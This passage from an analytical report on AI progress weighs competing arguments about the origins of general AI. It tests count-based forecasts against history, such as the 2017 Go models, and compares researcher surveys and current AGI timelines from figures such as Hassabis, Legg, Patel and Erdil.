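rate of new methods = √(labour × experiment compute)

If the supply of experiment compute stays on its old path, tripling the rate requires nine times as much labour. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure. Cotra settles on about 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic's staff estimated about 12 times in informal polls.

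The agreement is less impressive than it looks. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times for overall progress would require about 2.6 to 25 times as much labour under the same assumptions, leaving out the harder ideas. Infobae reports that METR also treated the staff polls as very weak evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If the code is as good as before, standard models imply that researchers' output has more than doubled. That is also consistent with Cotra's estimate, but it is a much weaker claim, and some of Kwa's colleagues dispute it.

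The later premises have less support. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in ideas, data or compute over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study and it isn't confident in the result. In Naam's data, AI agents do much worse on companies' everyday work than on benchmarks, which is a reason to doubt that the process will speed up smoothly.

The fourth premise is the hardest to test. Automated researchers could invent methods that need less data, which would help robotics, or better simulators, which would help both robotics and biology. Drug trials would still take years, but that might not matter for a general system as defined here, because many cognitive tasks don't depend on slow experiments. The METR study doesn't resolve this, because it measured only well-specified tasks.

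### Many specialised services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that there may be no single general system to trace back to a domain. People build AI to do particular tasks, Drexler wrote, and a large enough collection of these AI services could do anything a general system could. Some of the services would design and train new ones, so the collection could take on tasks nobody had planned for. The argument also depends on the collection being at least as useful as one agent with its own broad goals.

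Specialised systems such as Stockfish are still far ahead in some domains, and language models are increasingly used with them. There is also a little evidence that language models themselves have separate abilities. Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between models' scores on HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, though few models had been tested on both.

But AI development since 2019 has mostly gone against the prediction that developers would build a separate system for each service. Translation, summarising, programming and answering questions once needed different models, and one network now does them all. Benchmarks also largely agree on which models are best, which makes it hard to argue that these abilities have little in common.

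Drexler gave a partial answer in 2019, which was that broad knowledge doesn't require broad goals. A good translator has to know something about law, medicine and cooking but still only translates. Companies already use a single model as a programming assistant in one product and a customer-service agent in another, each with its own instructions and permissions. This is a good defence of Drexler's picture of how people will use AI, but it doesn't support the claim that general ability has many origins. If most of the services run on one language model, their training data still comes mainly from language.

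### Which premises the distribution of progress can test

Evidence about where AI has advanced bears on some premises in each argument and leaves others open:

| Argument | Progress so far bears on whether | It leaves open whether |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | One model can become good at many domains | Developers can add lasting learning without replacing the model |
| Experience | Reward can take a system past human examples | A system can do without human examples outside games |
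| World models | Language training is enough for physical tasks | Most cognitive tasks need physical knowledge |
| Automated research | AI is good at software and experiments | The speed-up compounds and reaches slower domains |
| Specialised services | Specialised systems still lead in some domains | They will keep their lead as general-purpose models improve |

The evidence in the middle column comes almost entirely from measures of ability. Model counts and compute totals add little. Language has most of the compute partly because the largest developers already believe the argument for language models, so using its share of compute as evidence for that argument would be circular. Even if those developers were wrong, the share would look the same for several years.

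Some results also fit more than one argument. LeCun would predict slow progress in robotics, but so would anyone who thinks robots merely lack data and an easy way to check their attempts. Rapid progress in mathematics fits the case for language models, because the models began with text, and the case for experience, because they improved through reward. To separate these two arguments, someone would have to get similar results without the text, as Ineffable says it is trying to do.

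The arguments can also all be right. Suppose language models automate enough of AI research to discover a way of learning from video and robot movements, and the first general system is built that way. LeCun would be right about its training data, Silver and Sutton perhaps about its method, and Cotra about the skill that made it possible. If "come from" refers to first tasks, the answer would depend on whether the new system counts as a successor to the language models that designed it.

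## Turning the distribution into a forecast and testing it on the past

Forecasts about the distribution of progress are easier to test than forecasts about where general systems will come from, which nobody can confirm until such a system exists. Many forecasts about distribution can be checked within a few years, and some old ones can be checked already.

### A question with one right answer

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict what share of the large-scale models released in 2027 will be language models. Two people could count the same data and get different answers, so the question needs rules:

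| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Source | Epoch AI's database |
| Threshold | Estimated training compute above 10^23 FLOP; models without an estimate don't count |
| Tagging | Every model with a language tag counts, whatever its other tags |
| Release dates | 1 January to 31 December 2027 |
| Late entries | Use a copy of the database saved on 30 June 2028 and ignore later changes |

Epoch AI can take months to add less prominent models, so a count on New Year's Day would miss some of them. A higher threshold would pick out the largest models better, but the counts for 10^23 FLOP go back to 2017.

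The simplest forecast assumes that the models of 2027 will come from the same mix as earlier ones. Before looking at any data, it treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If s of the n models so far were language models, the estimated share is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues listed 81 models, 69 of which were language models. Adding one to the count and two to the total gives an estimate of 70/83, or 84%, with a 95% interval for the underlying share of about 76% to 91%.

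The 69 models exclude five that combine vision and language, so this doesn't quite answer the question. Including them, as the tagging rule requires, raises the estimate to 75/83, or 90%, with an interval of 83% to 96%. If 100 models qualify in 2027, chance would widen the range for the actual share to roughly 80% to 98%.

The method passes an easy test. By October 2024 Epoch AI's list had grown by 140 models, and 124 of those, or 89%, were language models under the same rule. (Some of the 140 were probably older models that Epoch AI had only just found.)

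The interval is still too narrow because it treats every model as a separate piece of evidence. Meta alone had released a dozen downloadable large-scale models by April 2024, and these are unlikely to reflect a dozen independent decisions to work on language. If the list reflected only 20 independent decisions, 18 of them for language, the interval would be about 70% to 97%.

### The same method at the end of 2017

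At the end of 2017, the two known large-scale models both played Go. The formula gives (2 + 1) / (2 + 2), or a 75% chance that the next one would play games. The interval for the underlying share of game-playing models ran from 29% to 99%.

None of the next 79 models on the list played games. Under the method's probabilities, the chance of that was about 1 in 89,000. A more cautious forecaster might have started by treating all five domains as equally likely. The estimate for games would then have been 43%, and the chance of no games models among the next 79 would still have been only about 1 in 5,000.

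The forecast was wrong mainly because the reason for training large models changed. With 200 Go models instead of two, it would have been more confident and just as wrong. In *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, a written debate with the investor Michael Burry and others, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark recalls that in 2017 most people expected general systems to come from agents trained from scratch on harder and harder tasks. DeepMind and OpenAI were therefore building players for Go, StarCraft and Dota 2. Training on large collections of data then became more attractive because the transformer, a new network design, made it much more efficient, and scaling laws let developers predict how much a model would improve with more data and compute.

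Intervals calculated from past counts don't allow for a change in developers' reasons for training large models, but a forecaster can add that possibility by judgement. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a change before 2027, and that language's share is then equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The central estimate for language falls only from 90% to 86%, but the lower end of the interval drops from 83% to about 25%. The counts provide no basis for choosing 10% rather than 3% or 30%.

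Other evidence might have helped forecast the change. The paper that introduced the transformer came out in 2017, and the first two GPT models, both below the threshold, came out before any language model crossed it. Someone who followed those smaller models would have had a better chance of seeing the change coming than someone who counted the large ones.

### What AI researchers predicted

AI researchers know about such developments, so they might forecast better than a formula. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed them several times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey, in which 352 researchers who had published at two leading conferences estimated when 32 AI milestones would become feasible. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-funded labs could achieve it within a year if it chose to.

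Levermore (2023) checked which milestones AI had publicly reached by February 2023. The table combines the survey's median dates with those judgements and later results.

| Domain | Milestone | Predicted year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 2019 | Not by February 2023 |
| Games | Win half of games against the best StarCraft II players | 2022 | Not by February 2023 |
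| Games | Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Disputed; arguably 2020 |
| Language | Answer open-ended factual questions using the internet | 2026 | By February 2023 |
| Language | Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | Not by February 2023, but almost certainly since |
| Code | Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | By February 2023 |
| Mathematics | Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | Almost certainly by 2026 |
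| Mathematics | Routinely prove new theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | Largely in 2026 |

Researchers made their largest errors in mathematics, where they were decades too pessimistic. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think reached an officially certified gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, working in ordinary language and within the time limit. The research results of 2026 go well beyond both the Olympiad and the Putnam, a contest for university students. The theorem milestone is less clear-cut, because it requires the AI to work autonomously and choose what to prove.

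Researchers later made the same mistake. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, who expected AI to produce publishable theorems in 22 years and solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27. They expected a machine to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, a decade before it could solve such a problem. OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than three years after the survey, in September 2026, and Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis that November.

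In Levermore's figures from 2016, the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of proving publishable theorems by 2026, so the researchers hadn't ruled out rapid progress in mathematics. Reporting only the median date leaves out this chance of early success.

Professional forecasters also underestimated progress in mathematics. In a contest that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt set up in 2021, they predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022. Many thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the actual scores on such tests were so high that forecasters had considered them very unlikely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says AI experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did, but the 2026 report says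 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting other subjects, missed by the widest margins.

The computer scientist Christian Szegedy made one of the better forecasts in 2020. He noted that computers had surpassed people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they should surpass people at proving theorems by 2030. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), mathematicians laughed because he had only two data points, but the date now seems too cautious. Two data points are still not enough for a forecast, as the two Go models of 2017 show, and people remember Szegedy's because it turned out well.

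Researchers were also too pessimistic about language and code, but by a few years rather than decades, and they soon began to correct this. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the median date for an AI-written bestseller moved from 2059 in 2016 to 2034 in a 2019 survey. Grace and colleagues had published the 2016 date as 2049, so the forecast moved earlier by either 25 years or 15.

In games, researchers were somewhat too optimistic about Angry Birds and StarCraft. Part of that error may come from developers' choices, since the survey asked what a lab could do and Levermore could only check what labs had done. AlphaStar was already close to the level of the top StarCraft players in 2019, and DeepMind might have beaten the best of them by 2022 if it had kept trying. Levermore marked the Atari milestone as unmet, although Agent57 had arguably met it in 2020, at least by the usual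 human baseline.

Researchers were more clearly too optimistic about robots. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but Levermore found that none could.

The sizes of these errors aren't fully comparable across domains, because only milestones forecast for the distant future can arrive decades early. A milestone forecast for 2059 also can't be late yet. Mathematics had the most distant dates, so its milestones had the most room to arrive early. Even so, a median forecast of 43 years was badly wrong for a milestone reached in ten.

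### Whether the researchers knew which domains would lead

Levermore also calculated a Brier score for the 2016 forecasts, which is the average squared difference between the probability assigned to an event and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21, which Levermore considers fairly good.

It looks less impressive next to a simpler forecast. Levermore estimates that the researchers expected about nine of the 32 milestones by then, and judges that ten had happened. Giving every milestone the same 28% chance (9/32) would have scored 0.22. The researchers were about right on the number, but their views on which milestones would come first barely improved the score. They did seem to have some idea of the order, since the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled the dates among the milestones.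 Levermore also rounded many of their probabilities down, which may have made their forecasts look worse than they were.

The wording of the question can matter as much as the domain. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. They asked others for the probability that this would happen by fixed years. The first group's combined answer was 17 years away, while the second group's answers implied it was 34 years away.

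### Current forecasts of general AI

The 2023 survey's forecast, averaged across the two kinds of question, was a 50% chance of such machines by 2047. Four prominent current forecasts have earlier dates, but they are for different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | A system with all human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Shane Legg | An agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 50% chance by 2028 (as of September 2026) |
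| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Hassabis gave these dates in October 2026. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* attributes part of his growing confidence to progress with agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and use tools. He had estimated five to ten years in January, and about 2030, give or take a year, in May. The critic Gary Marcus, in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, sides with the January estimate because Hassabis's own definition requires inventing new theories and controlling a body as well as solving problems. Hassabis has also acknowledged that he uses some of his urgent language to get governments to prepare.

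Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, is forecasting something easier: he gives "minimal AGI" a 50% chance by 2028. He expects "full" AGI, which includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. To test for minimal AGI, he would use a broad set of ordinary tasks, then have teams of people spend months looking for weak points. In September 2026 he was still comfortable with the 50% estimate, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

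Of the four, Patel, a podcaster, relies most openly on a single domain, mathematics. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes the 2030 forecast. In *Grant Sanderson*, Patel explains the forecast by arguing that AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in any other field, so mathematics shows what will happen in the others.

Patel's own experience is a reason for caution. Three years earlier, Patel had asked Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, whether an AI that won Olympiad gold would amount to AGI. Sanderson expected it to be one more benchmark, and Patel now agrees. The surveys are another reason for caution, since progress in mathematics came decades earlier than researchers expected, while progress in robotics came later. The argument is stronger for AI research, where programs can check much of the work, than as a claim about every field.

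Patel has also changed position quickly. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was "moderately bearish" about the short term and argued that developers wouldn't need to train models on skills such as using Excel if those models were close to learning as people do. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still thinks this weakness in learning limits how useful models are, but now expects AI to speed up its own development.

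Erdil, an AI researcher, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), puts it above 50%. Erdil's forecasts for 2027 are easier to check than either probability. Erdil expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Researchers in 2016 expected laundry-folding robots by about 2022.
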